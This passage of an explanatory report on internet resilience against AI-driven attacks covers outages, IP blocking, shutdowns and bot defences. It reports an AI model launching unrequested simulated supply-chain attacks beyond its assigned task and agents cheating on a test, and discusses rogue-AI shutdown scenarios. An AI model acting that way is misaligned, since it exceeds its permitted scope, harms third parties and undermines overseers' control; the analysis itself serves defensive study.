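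| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file in a bot-detection system | Many sites, including X and ChatGPT | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in total |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Dormant bug and extra traffic | Over 7.4 million user reports from more than 70 countries | 23 hours 50 minutes |

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for intruders. One of its updates referred to a 21st input field when the program supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. Many could not restart normally to receive a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. The failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices (Business Standard, *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario*, 2026). Microsoft estimated that it hit less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but the effects were widespread because CrowdStrike's customers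 included many large organisations on which other people depended.

At Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, two automated processes interfered with each other and left the address record for a database service in Virginia empty. The database was working, but other programs couldn't find it. Amazon restored the record within three hours, but failures in systems that relied on the database continued for about twelve more hours.

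Cloudflare's outage began when a change to a database doubled the size of a file used to distinguish bots from people. The software that handles visitors' requests crashed because the file exceeded its size limit, which made websites unreachable for everyone. Staff at first suspected a large attack. In December 2025 Cloudflare hurriedly changed its systems to protect customers from a severe flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The change caused errors in 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes.

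Microsoft's cloud also failed, between the Amazon and Cloudflare outages. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* attributes the eight-hour disruption to a faulty configuration change, which a safety check missed because of a bug.

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 lasted nearly 24 hours, longer than any of these late-2025 outages. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that about 15 hours before it started, Microsoft had moved Teams chat traffic onto the gateway servers that handled email. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateways' capacity was out of service for another reason. The extra load triggered a bug that had been dormant since July. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers were affected at the peak, because each failure pushed more traffic onto the rest. British hospitals cancelled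 some operations, and delays affected urgent cancer referrals.

Organisations that ran Microsoft's software on their own servers were somewhat spared, according to *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026). This is an example of the diversity Misra describes. Other clouds and most websites also stayed up, as they had during the earlier failures. These outages support Misra's argument that taking down the whole internet would be extremely difficult, but they also support Vardi, since one company's mistake disrupted hospitals in several countries.

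The Microsoft outage also helps put Amodei's damage figure in perspective. The Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated that the outage cost about $7 billion. If each day of disruption cost that much, the damage would reach $200 billion in about a month. Over that time, people would find substitutes for some services, but businesses that could survive a single day's disruption might fail.

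### When the owner can't reverse the damage

All of these companies kept control of their systems, so they could undo a change, restart the machines and trust that nobody was sabotaging the repair. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft lost no email because messages waited in a queue until the service recovered. The November 2026 outage is therefore good evidence of how many people depend on one supplier, but it can't reliably show how long an attack would leave them without service.

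A hostile intruder could delete data and backups, and use a second way in after defenders had closed the first. Investigators would have to find every change the intruder had made before they could safely reconnect anything. Maersk's chairman said that after the NotPetya attack the company had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days even with an extraordinary effort. Maersk had a large budget, and if thousands of companies needed to rebuild at once, they would compete for the same specialists.

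Attackers can also choose their timing. The Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare failures of late 2025 happened within 30 days of each other but did not overlap, so people could often switch to a service that still worked. An attacker with access to all three companies could disable them together. But the attacker would first have to break into each company separately. All three are among the best-defended in the world, and a mistake in one intrusion might expose the others.

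### Attacks through software suppliers

Past attacks give some support to Rahul Madduluri's argument that a swarm needs to compromise only a few widely used suppliers. The Russian hackers behind NotPetya reached businesses all over Ukraine by breaking into one small company. In 2020, another group of Russian hackers added spying code to an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Millions of computers crashed in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, which suggests how quickly a malicious one could spread.

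An attacker who breaks into a supplier must still alter the product and get the altered version past the supplier's checks without anyone noticing. OpenAI's agents left Hugging Face's published software untouched, but this is only partly reassuring, because they were trying to cheat on a test and had little reason to tamper with the software.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in a fully simulated environment, and the model sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for, against targets outside its assigned task. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that this happened in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute used a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The result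 is evidence that the model can plan and complete such an attack without being told to. The tests did not measure how often it would succeed against a real supplier whose staff are watching, or how often the public version would succeed with its filters on.

### Whether patching can keep up

All three worms discussed in detail here used flaws for which a patch already existed. Patches came out six months before Slammer, 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya. In each case, installing the patch promptly would have made owners much safer.

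Attackers now leave owners far less time to repair flaws. Surnow's *Who Pays?* says that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Such figures depend on which flaws one counts, and attackers never use most flaws. But owners clearly take longer than 1.5 days. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that companies fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the flaws it studied in equipment at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, during the year, and that the median repair took 32 days.

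The logistic model gives a rough idea of how much faster patching would help. A worm that tries random addresses finds victims less often when fewer machines are vulnerable, so β falls with N. If owners had patched nine in ten of the machines that Slammer infected beforehand, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 to 85 seconds. It would still have infected nearly all of the remaining 7,500 machines within half an hour. Patching before an outbreak therefore greatly reduces the damage, but owners would still have no time to patch once a fast worm started spreading.

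AI can help defenders find flaws first. According to Surnow, large technology companies using Mythos found over 10,000 flaws within a month of its release, five to ten times their previous rate. But somebody must then write and test a patch for each flaw, and every owner must install it. Many cheap cameras and television boxes never receive patches, so finding more of their flaws mostly helps attackers.

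Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by restricting access to Mythos. For the first two months, only about 50 organisations that run critical infrastructure could use it, and later about 200 could. Surnow points out that this leaves out small companies, which also have less money and staff for security. They still benefit when a large supplier fixes software that everybody uses, but not when the flaw is in their own systems. Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could search small companies' networks for flaws without giving those companies the model.

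Respondents to the GovAI survey considered a similar policy, in which approved defenders would get unrestricted models four months before everyone else could download them. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk, but opinions differed widely on how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough, and Verizon's figures support this doubt, since companies had failed to fully repair nearly half the flaws within a year. Respondents also thought that keeping models private and making them refuse dangerous requests would reduce the risk, though mainly from less skilled attackers.

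Faster patching also carries risk. CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of computers because it reached them all at nearly the same time. A company that sends an update to a few customers first can catch many such mistakes, but leaves everyone else exposed for longer. A slow release can still miss a bug. Microsoft introduced the update behind its 2026 outage over several weeks, and the bug caused no trouble for more than three months.

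Suppliers can also limit how far a failure spreads. Microsoft plans to divide its gateways into smaller groups, so one overloaded group is less likely to bring down the rest. Customers can also keep a second supplier, as some of Dyn's customers did after the 2016 attack. However, running a complicated service with two cloud providers costs much more than keeping lookup records with two companies.

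Moving away from large suppliers has its own risks. In early 2021 hackers used flaws in Microsoft's email software to break into tens of thousands of organisations that ran it on their own servers, while Microsoft's own email service was not affected. In November 2026, however, organisations with their own email servers were better off. A small organisation that leaves a large supplier is less exposed to that supplier's failures, but it has to install every patch itself, often within days.

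## What is lost when large parts of the internet are blocked

Companies often take weeks to install a patch, but a network operator can block an internet address in seconds. Some blocks stop traffic from an address, such as a flood from a hijacked camera. Others stop traffic to an address, such as requests to a server that commands a botnet. Both kinds also affect everyone else who uses the address.

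| Target of the block | Who can impose it | How fast | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One address | Any website or network, or a court or regulator that gives orders to access providers | Seconds on one website, 30 minutes across Italy | Somebody deletes the rule, or it expires |
| A range of neighbouring addresses | The same | The same | The same, but later users of the addresses may not know about the block |
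| A cloud provider or other network | The same | Minutes, using published address lists | The same |
| Visitors from one country | Any website or content delivery network | Minutes, using a database of where addresses are | The same |
| A country's own connections | Its government, through the access providers | Minutes to hours | The government withdraws its order |
| The global internet | Nobody alone | About a day by one method, if it worked | Operators around the world restore service |

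### Many households behind one address

Suppose 500 subscribers of an internet provider share one IP address, and 5 of them have infected devices. A website that blocks the address stops the attack traffic from those 5 but also cuts off the other 495, or 99 uninfected subscribers for every infected one.

A website under attack from a large botnet would have to block many addresses. If 1 per cent of households have an infected device, and infections occur at random, the chance that 500 households sharing an address include at least one with an infected device is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. A website that blocked every address used by an infected device would lose 1 per cent of the households that have their own address, but nearly all of those that share one with 499 others. If only one household in a thousand were infected, it would still block 39 per cent of the shared addresses. These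 figures are upper limits, because infections cluster in some places and a botnet rarely uses all its devices against one website.

Website owners already treat shared addresses more harshly than others. In *One IP address, many users*, a 2025 study of traffic on Cloudflare's network, Giotsas and Fayed trained software to recognise addresses that internet providers share among subscribers, and it classified 98 per cent of addresses correctly in tests. Cloudflare's bot detector flagged a median of 4.8 per cent of requests from shared addresses and 4.7 per cent from other addresses. The average was lower for shared addresses, at 7 per cent compared with 13.1 per cent, because some unshared addresses send only automated traffic. Yet Cloudflare's customers limited the number of requests from shared addresses three times as often.

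This is probably because these limits count requests per address, and hundreds of households sharing an address send more requests than one household does. The limits slow people down or turn them away temporarily, so they do less harm than a permanent block.

Poorer countries probably bear most of the burden. North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, and countries that came online later had to share what was left. Giotsas and Fayed found heavy address sharing in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, with more users per shared address in Africa than on any other continent. However, they did not publish how often websites block users in each country.

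The access provider is much better placed to act, because it can look up which subscriber was using the shared address at a given moment if the website reports the exact time and connection. It can then disconnect 5 households instead of 500. But the website can block the address immediately, without waiting for the provider to respond.

### Many websites behind one address

Content delivery networks also put thousands of websites behind one IP address and tell them apart by the domain name in each request. Blocking that address therefore blocks every site behind it, an effect that a Spanish court order has made unusually easy to observe.

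In December 2024 a commercial court in Barcelona ordered Spain's internet providers to block addresses that carried pirated broadcasts of matches in LaLiga, the country's top football league. The blocks began in February 2025. According to coinerella's blog post *First, You Got To Get Mad*, the ruling lists 123 addresses but lets the applicants add "successor" addresses at their discretion, and the blocks have continued into the 2026/27 season. TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain* reports that providers block about 3,000 addresses almost every weekend.

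OONI, a non-profit that measures censorship through volunteers who run its app, compared connections from Spain with connections from Frankfurt between January and June 2026. It also looked up the IP addresses of 9.2 million popular domains. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports that the blocks affected 554,507 of these domains, about 6 per cent, at some point. Blocking 4 to 20 addresses was usually enough to affect more than 400,000 domains within one hour.

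| Network | Blocked addresses | Affected domains |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare (main network) | 2,218 | 501,305 |
| Squarespace, a website builder | 1 | 18,592 |
| Amazon (main network) | 4,286 | 11,647 |

Roughly a hundred of the 7,441 affected addresses seem to have hosted nearly all the affected domains. One access provider, Digi, intercepted connections to the other 7,334, but these hosted only 10,759 domains. Amazon usually gives each customer separate addresses, so blocking one of them affects few other websites.

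The affected websites included those of the Australian Senate, Amnesty International in Ireland and a court in Bergamo, none of which had anything to do with football. Payment platforms were also affected, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare wants to fix Spain’s blocking of illegal football streams*. The list also includes sites that distribute software, such as Linux Mint and a Turkish mirror of Debian. This is more worrying for anyone who wants to use blocks against a worm, because a careless block could cut people off from the updates they need.

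The number of domains is a poor measure of the harm to people in Spain. Hardly anyone there needs the Australian Senate's website, but losing a payment service for two hours can cost a shop money. OONI didn't measure how many visits failed. It probably missed some blocked addresses because its volunteers test only a limited set of websites, so the count of 554,507 domains is more likely to be too low than too high.

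The Spanish blocks are at least short. Most providers impose them shortly before a match and lift them soon after it ends. In a 2023 discussion paper that OONI cites, the EU's intellectual property office had recommended limiting blocks to the live event and leaving out addresses known to host many websites. Leaving out those addresses would have prevented most of the damage, but pirates could then have used them to avoid being blocked.

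### Italy's 30-minute rule

Italy's Piracy Shield scheme shows how hard it can be to undo a block. Since February 2024, copyright holders have been able to submit the IP addresses and domain names of illegal streams to a platform run by the communications regulator, AGCOM. Access providers must block them within 30 minutes. Copyright holders have to supply evidence, but neither AGCOM nor the access providers check it before the block takes effect.

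Within a month of the launch, the platform blocked a Cloudflare address, which made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. In October 2024 a copyright holder submitted a domain name for blocking that Google Drive and YouTube depend on. The block lasted several hours, but some people were affected until the next day because lookup services had stored the wrong answer.

Italy at first had no procedure for lifting a block. Since late 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to do so within five days, but the list of blocked addresses is secret, so they may never discover why Italian visitors have disappeared. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, checked a leaked copy of the list against two public lookup pages. By June 2025 the list contained 10,918 addresses, and 98.6 per cent of them were still blocked. The researchers visited the websites at those addresses and found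 510 that clearly had nothing to do with streaming, including those of a car mechanic and a nunnery, and 19 Albanian websites that shared one address.

This number is much smaller than Spain's half a million, partly because the researchers counted only working websites whose purpose they could confirm by hand. But the blocks lasted far longer, affecting bystanders' domains for about 320 days on average. A Portuguese hosting company rented an address that was already on the list, noticed that its customers' emails to Italy were failing, and asked for a replacement without learning the cause. Another 451 addresses stayed blocked after their owners leased them to somebody else.

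The Italian list can also be used to estimate the effect of blocking whole ranges to stop attackers from moving to neighbouring addresses. The 10,918 listed addresses were in 2,134 ranges of 256 addresses each. Blocking all of those ranges would have covered 546,304 addresses, or 50 for every one on the list. The proportion of listed addresses varies widely between hosting companies. At GZ Remittance, 1,035 listed addresses were in just 15 ranges, so more than a quarter of the addresses in those ranges were on the list. At the large French company OVH, only about one in 176 was. A range block might be reasonable at GZ Remittance, but it would do great harm at OVH.

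The blocking probably didn't stop the pirates. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names for which the researchers had historical records, 4,039 later pointed to at least one address that wasn't on the list. Some may have moved for ordinary reasons, but evasion is a plausible explanation for many.

Piracy Shield also creates two dangers for a country under cyberattack. The list included 15 addresses of companies that protect websites from floods of traffic, so a site that moved behind one of those addresses during an attack could have become unreachable from Italy. Sommese and colleagues also warn that a hostile party with access to the platform could ask it to block critical services. Access providers would then cause the outage themselves within half an hour, and the attacker wouldn't need a botnet.

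AGCOM has expanded the system despite these errors. Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance* reports that over 65,000 domain names and around 14,000 IP addresses have been blocked. Cloudflare refused to register for the scheme. *Standing up for the open Internet*, by Nemeroff and Terrell, presents the company's view that the scheme protects large rights holders at the expense of everyone else. In June 2026, a court in Lazio rejected Cloudflare's challenge to its €14.25 million fine for non-compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* (2026).

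AGCOM does have a reasonable argument. It says that a very large share of the illegal sites use Cloudflare, and Cloudflare could refuse requests for one of these sites without affecting the others at the same address. An access provider usually can't be that precise, so some of the harm to bystanders comes from blocking without Cloudflare's cooperation. The same would be true if an attacker hid a command server behind a content delivery network.

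### A whole cloud provider or country

Large cloud providers and content delivery networks publish their address ranges so that customers can set their firewalls to allow traffic from them, but anyone can use the same lists to block it. Cloudflare's list for IPv4, the older type of address, has 15 ranges containing about 1.5 million addresses, or less than 0.04 per cent of the 4.3 billion that exist. Cloudflare says that about a fifth of all websites use its network, so an access provider that blocked those 15 ranges would make roughly a fifth of the web unreachable for its subscribers. The Spanish data support at least the order of magnitude, because 2,218 Cloudflare addresses accounted for 5.4 per cent of the domains OONI looked up.

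Amazon's 100 million or more addresses are at least 2.3 per cent of the total. The share of services that would disappear with them is harder to estimate, because many of Amazon's machines do work that the public never sees, such as processing payments for a shop whose website is hosted elsewhere. Amazon receives nearly 30 per cent of spending in the cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group. A complete block would go further than the October 2025 failure, which began in Virginia, because it would remove Amazon's services in every region. However, only people on the networks that imposed the block would lose access.

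More often, websites block a cloud provider by refusing visitors from its addresses. In March 2025 SourceHut, which hosts programmers' code, blocked several cloud providers, including Google's and Microsoft's, because of the load from automated crawlers. Few people browse the web from rented servers, but programmers often use them to fetch code and test it automatically, and those tests would fail.

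AI tools that fetch a page for one person also send their requests from cloud providers' addresses. In Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), Mike Masnick describes giving an AI tool an article's sources so it can check his facts. He accepts that a website may want to keep out programs that copy everything, but thinks it is a mistake to treat a single reader's request the same way. A website that blocks a whole cloud provider can't make that distinction.

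Country blocks are just as imprecise. In March 2025, an administrator of the Fedora Linux project blocked all of Brazil from one of its code-hosting services after narrower measures had failed to stop crawlers. The block shut out a country of more than 200 million people to stop traffic from far fewer machines, which may have sent it through residential proxies without the owners' knowledge. A country block can work if an attack comes from one country and the website has few visitors there. It would have done little against the flood that Cloudflare absorbed in 2025 from devices in 113 countries.

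### National shutdowns

A government can go much further by ordering access providers to disconnect their customers, as Egypt did during the protests of January 2011. Within about half an hour, most of the country's networks stopped announcing their addresses to the rest of the world, and they stayed offline for five days. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, or at least $18 million a day. This didn't include losses in other industries that relied on the internet, such as tourism.

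The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2016 that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people without the internet. For the United States, with about 340 million people, that comes to roughly $800 million a day. That figure looks too low today, because the Anderson Economic Group's estimate for the one-day Microsoft outage of November 2026 was nearly nine times as high, even though most of the internet kept working. Both numbers are estimates rather than measurements. Such estimates generally multiply the size of an economy by an assumed dependence on the internet, and they leave out harm that has no price.

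Some of that harm is severe. Shutdowns affect healthcare, education and personal safety, and in war zones they make it harder for aid workers to reach people and for civilians to find safe routes out, according to Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025). Some people have got around shutdowns with satellite terminals, foreign SIM cards near borders and networks that pass messages directly between devices, but these usually help only people with technical skills, and most others stay offline.

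One weakness of blocking as a defence against AI agents is that a capable agent is more likely than the average person to get around it. Cutting a country off from the rest of the world also doesn't stop infected devices inside it from attacking one another if the domestic networks keep running.

### Trying to switch off the global internet

If AI agents had already spread around the world, a shutdown in one country wouldn't contain them. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers whether the United States could shut down the whole internet at short notice. He imagines a much worse threat than Amodei's botnet, an AI that can survive without human maintainers and is about to cause a catastrophe. He examines three methods.

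**Withdrawing routes.** A small number of very large networks carry traffic between all the others. If they all stopped announcing routes at once, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. To cause this, the US government would have to control almost all of the companies that run these networks at the same time, and most are probably based elsewhere. Other networks might also detect the change and automatically reverse it, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.

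Vermeer considers stopping name lookup the easier option because twelve organisations run the 13 root servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Lookup services keep copies of recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The bigger problem is that software can use numerical addresses without looking up names, as Slammer did.

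**Cutting physical connections.** Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. He thinks a complete disconnection is impossible on any useful timescale because satellites and large companies' private links would still work.

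Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and would probably not be fully effective. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from infected machines without the internet to coordinate. They would also have no easy way to distribute patches, which is a serious drawback if the shutdown was meant to gain time for patching.

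The paper is preliminary, and Vermeer reasons from how the internet works without running simulations or estimating costs. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre. His conclusion is therefore an argument against a global shutdown, but not against blocking a few hundred servers that control a botnet. He thinks governments that planned together before a crisis would have better options than any one country acting alone.

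Governments would also need to know who was behind the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Finding out who was responsible emerged as a key need in deciding how to deal with other countries. That can take days even in a much smaller attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion, it still didn't know whose agents had broken in.

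### When a block is worth its cost

A simple rule helps to compare the harm a block prevents with the harm it causes:

net benefit = H·T − C·D.

A block prevents harm only until attackers move to new addresses, but it imposes costs on bystanders for as long as it lasts. Suppose a block prevents $2 million of harm an hour, attackers get around it after 3 hours, and it costs bystanders $0.5 million an hour for 24 hours. It would prevent $6 million of harm but cost bystanders $12 million, a net loss of $6 million.

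Changing any one of these numbers can reverse the result.

| Change | Net benefit | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| The operator lifts the block after 3 hours | +$4.5 million | D = 12 hours |
| Attackers need 12 hours to move | +$12 million | T = 6 hours |
| A narrower block costs bystanders $0.1 million an hour | +$3.6 million | C = $0.25 million |
| The attack does $5 million of harm an hour | +$3 million | H = $4 million |

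The duration is usually the easiest to change, because the operator controls it. If the operator lifts the block as soon as attackers have moved, D equals T and the net benefit becomes (H − C)·T. The block is then worthwhile if it averts more harm per hour than it causes. If the block in the example lasted 320 days, the average for blocked bystanders in Italy, its $6 million benefit would outweigh the cost to bystanders only if that cost was below about $780 an hour.

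The costs are much harder to know. Even the harm from Spanish football piracy is disputed. Sommese and colleagues cite a LaLiga estimate of about €200 million a year, while OONI cites one of €600–700 million, and neither figure measures how much of the loss a block prevents. For a shutdown of the United States, C would be about $33 million an hour by Deloitte's formula. In the example, such a shutdown would cost more than it saved even if it stopped the attack completely.

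The person who decides on a block is also rarely among the people it harms by accident. A copyright holder in Italy loses nothing when a Portuguese company's emails fail, and a small American shop may not care that it has blocked a shared IP address in Kenya. People in that position tend to block too widely and leave old blocks in place.

Still, blocking is useful in an emergency because a website can refuse an address immediately, without knowing who is behind the attack or asking anyone's permission, whereas taking down a botnet can take months or years. Some wider blocks lack this advantage, because a national shutdown needs access providers to comply and a global one needs cooperation that probably wouldn't come in time.

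A block can also be worth far more than H·T if defenders use the time to fix the underlying problem. Suppose the attack in the example would otherwise continue for 48 hours, but the 3 hours before attackers move are enough to install a filter that stops it for good. The block then averts $96 million of harm and costs bystanders $12 million. This requires a fix that people can install within hours. A content delivery network can sometimes protect many customers that quickly by changing its own filters, but the owners of a million old television boxes can't fix them all in that time.

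Attackers may not need to move to avoid a block if the attack is short. Most floods end within ten minutes, so a block that starts afterwards affects only bystanders, unless the attack resumes.

Operators can reduce the harm by blocking traffic more selectively. The Slammer worm sent all its copies to one port, a number that identifies which service incoming data is for. Operators could therefore discard traffic to that port without blocking web pages or email. This filtering disabled a useful function of some databases but didn't disconnect any households. Filtering by port would be much less effective against a worm that rewrote itself to use the same ports as ordinary web traffic.

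Sommese and colleagues want Italy to stop blocking by address. They would allow blocks on domain names only as a last resort and only during a live event, and they want AGCOM to publish each block and notify the owner at once. Defenders against a botnet might need to keep some details secret, and they can't know when an attack will end. But they could give every block an expiry time and renew it only if attack traffic is still arriving. That rule would have freed the Portuguese company's address long before its emails failed.

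## Limiting, slowing and charging automated visitors

Many websites struggle with automated visitors even when nobody is attacking them. Search engines and AI companies run crawlers, which are programs that fetch many pages and keep copies. AI agents also fetch pages for individual users. Blocking their addresses can shut out people too, so website owners have tried milder measures. They can limit how much each visitor fetches, watch how visitors behave, make the visitor's computer do some computation for each request, or charge for access.

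### How much traffic is automated

According to Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026), Cloudflare found that bots sent 57.5 per cent of requests for web pages in June 2026. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which analyses Cloudflare's public data, puts the bots' share of all web requests that month at 34.8 per cent. The second figure also counts requests for images, fonts and scripts, which a person's browser fetches along with the page but many bots do not. Both figures can be right if a page opened by a person generates about two and a half times as many requests as a page opened by a bot.

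Bots' share of all requests rose from 30.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5 per cent a year later. Part of the increase may not be real, because the share jumped by about two percentage points in several unrelated countries at once on 24 September 2026. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies visitors.

Other companies count different things. Chang (2026), an executive at the security company Thales, puts bots at 53 per cent of all internet traffic, but Thales measures the applications it protects, where bots are unusually common. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) counts only AI bots, on the websites of publishers that use its services. It found one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in the last quarter of 2025, up from one for every 200 at the start of that year. Akamai's *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based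 Business Models* (2025) reports that AI bot activity rose by 300 per cent in a year but was still just under 1 per cent of bot traffic on its platform.

| Publisher | Figure | What it counts | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 57.5% bots (June 2026) | Requests for web pages | Content delivery, bot detection, tools to charge crawlers |
| Cloudflare | 35.5% bots (third quarter of 2026) | All web requests | The same |
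| Thales | 53% bots (2026 report) | Traffic to applications it protects | Bot protection |
| TollBit | 1 AI bot per 31 people (late 2025) | Visits to publishers' websites | Paywalls for bots, licensed access |
| Akamai | AI bots nearly 1% of bot traffic (2025) | Bots on its platform | Content delivery, bot protection |

All of these companies earn more if website owners worry about bots. They also define AI bots very differently. TechnologyChecker's reading of Cloudflare's data put AI-related bots at about a third of bot traffic in June 2026. Akamai's figure was about 1 per cent some months earlier, and even another fourfold rise would have brought it to only 4 per cent.

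TollBit's figure is probably too low because it leaves out bots that websites mistake for people, and every commercial scraping tool TollBit tested posed as an ordinary Chrome browser.

### Crawlers that overload small sites

The number of requests is a poor guide to the load they cause. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of its page views but 65 per cent of the traffic that takes the most resources to serve. People mostly read popular articles, and data centres near them keep copies of these. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres.

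This problem is worse for websites that host programmers' code, because their servers must generate many pages from a project's history each time someone requests them. SourceHut's founder, Drew DeVault, wrote in March 2025 that crawlers were requesting those pages and causing dozens of brief outages a week. He was spending 20 to 100 per cent of his working time each week fending them off.

Libraries and archives report similar trouble. When the Confederation of Open Access Repositories surveyed 66 online archives of research in 2025, over 90 per cent reported visits from aggressive bots, usually more than once a week, and said these often caused slowdowns or outages. Of 43 museums, libraries and archives surveyed by the GLAM-E Lab that year, 39 had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those blamed crawlers collecting training data for AI. In both surveys, institutions with problems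 were probably more likely to respond. But many in the second survey hadn't noticed the bots until their service failed, so other institutions may be close to their limits without knowing it.

None of these crawlers was trying to take a site offline, so somebody who did want to would need very little.

Conroy estimates in *Making AI search smarter* that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots on Cloudflare's network is wasted on pages that haven't changed since the last visit. Cloudflare is testing a signal that would tell crawlers when they can skip a page. A website can also list the pages it wants crawlers to avoid in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. According to TollBit figures reported by Digiday, 30 per cent of AI bots' page fetches in late 2025 went against explicit instructions in that file.

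### Limits on requests per address

A rate limit is a maximum number of requests that a website will answer from one visitor in a given time. The website usually identifies visitors by their internet addresses, so

largest possible load = number of addresses × limit per address.

Suppose the town library allows each address 30 searches a minute. A crawler with one address can make only one search every two seconds, which the library's database can easily handle. But the database fails at about 1,000 searches a second, and 2,000 addresses can reach that rate without any of them breaking the rule. If the library allowed only one search a minute, an attacker would need 60,000 addresses, which is still a small botnet, and a reader who misspelled a title would have to wait a minute to try again.

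Ordinary scrapers already spread their requests across many addresses. One tool that TollBit tested used at least ten within one second. DeVault described crawlers that used tens of thousands of addresses, mostly residential. No address made more than one request in any period he measured, so a limit on requests per address would not have stopped them.

Limiting requests by address can also restrict legitimate users who share one. If 300 pupils at a school share an address, a limit of 30 searches a minute allows each of them, on average, one search every ten minutes.

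The library could instead limit the total number of searches, whoever makes them. Suppose readers make 100 searches a second and a botnet makes 1,667, as in the earlier example of a million devices each searching once every ten minutes. If the library answers 1,000 searches a second, chosen at random, the database keeps running and simple pages such as the opening hours stay available, but 43 per cent of readers' searches fail. To answer more of the readers' searches within the same limit, the library has to tell readers from bots.

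### Watching a whole session

A human-verification screen checks a visitor at one moment, usually at login or checkout. Elmore and Wolters write in *Introducing Precursor* that each day Cloudflare's checkbox, Turnstile, runs nearly 3 billion times and the company's network analyses over a trillion requests. Turnstile therefore runs about once for every 330 requests. A bot that gets past it can often act freely afterwards.

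Precursor, which Cloudflare began offering to all customers on 13 July 2026, monitors visitors' behaviour continuously as they use a site. Cloudflare adds a small program to each page, which runs in the visitor's browser. The program records mouse movements, typing rhythm (but not which keys the visitor presses) and whether the page is visible, and sends these records to Cloudflare at regular intervals.

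Cloudflare's servers then look for inconsistent behaviour, such as typing when no text field is selected, and for pointer movement that a human hand would be unlikely to produce. A person's wrist tends to move the pointer in an arc with a slight tremor, and people take a moment to click a box after seeing it. Simple bots move the pointer in straight lines or perfect curves. A bot can add random wobbles, but it has to imitate a person convincingly for the whole visit, and it can't start afresh by reloading the page. According to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026), the system can also withdraw a pass that a visitor has already earned if their later behaviour looks suspicious.

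It is unclear how well this works. Cloudflare's announcement gives no error rates, and no outside researcher seems to have published a test. The evidence from the puzzle benchmarks is mixed. Behavioural checks stopped most agents, but one got past them using specially designed software.

Mistaking people for bots matters just as much. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which bot-detection systems made errors on real traffic, producing "soft block" rates of 7 to 15 per cent. If Precursor did as badly on a website with 10,000 human visitors a day, it would obstruct 700 to 1,500 of them. People who use a keyboard or screen reader instead of a mouse may be at particular risk, but Elmore and Wolters don't discuss them.

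Precursor also collects more information about every visitor. CyberInsider calls it a significant expansion of monitoring inside visitors' browsers. Elmore and Wolters say that Cloudflare doesn't tie the records to accounts or lasting profiles and doesn't show the behavioural signals to its customers.

Watching how visitors behave during a session does little to stop a crawler that makes only one request from each address, because there is almost no behaviour, such as mouse movement, to observe. Website owners can choose a stricter setting that challenges anyone without a verified session, but they then rely on the challenge again to screen first visits.

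### Puzzles for the visitor's computer

A computational puzzle makes the visitor's computer do some work before the page appears. The best-known example is Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after a crawler overloaded Iaso's server. Many open-source projects now use it.

The website sends the browser a random string of characters. The browser appends a number to the string and calculates a hash, a fixed-length result that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. It tries different numbers until the hash begins with k zero bits. Each attempt has a 1 in 2^k chance of success, so the browser needs 2^k attempts on average, while the website can check the answer with a single calculation.

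Anubis has commonly used k = 16, or 65,536 attempts on average. At one million attempts a second,

- one page takes 65,536 / 1,000,000 = 0.07 seconds, and
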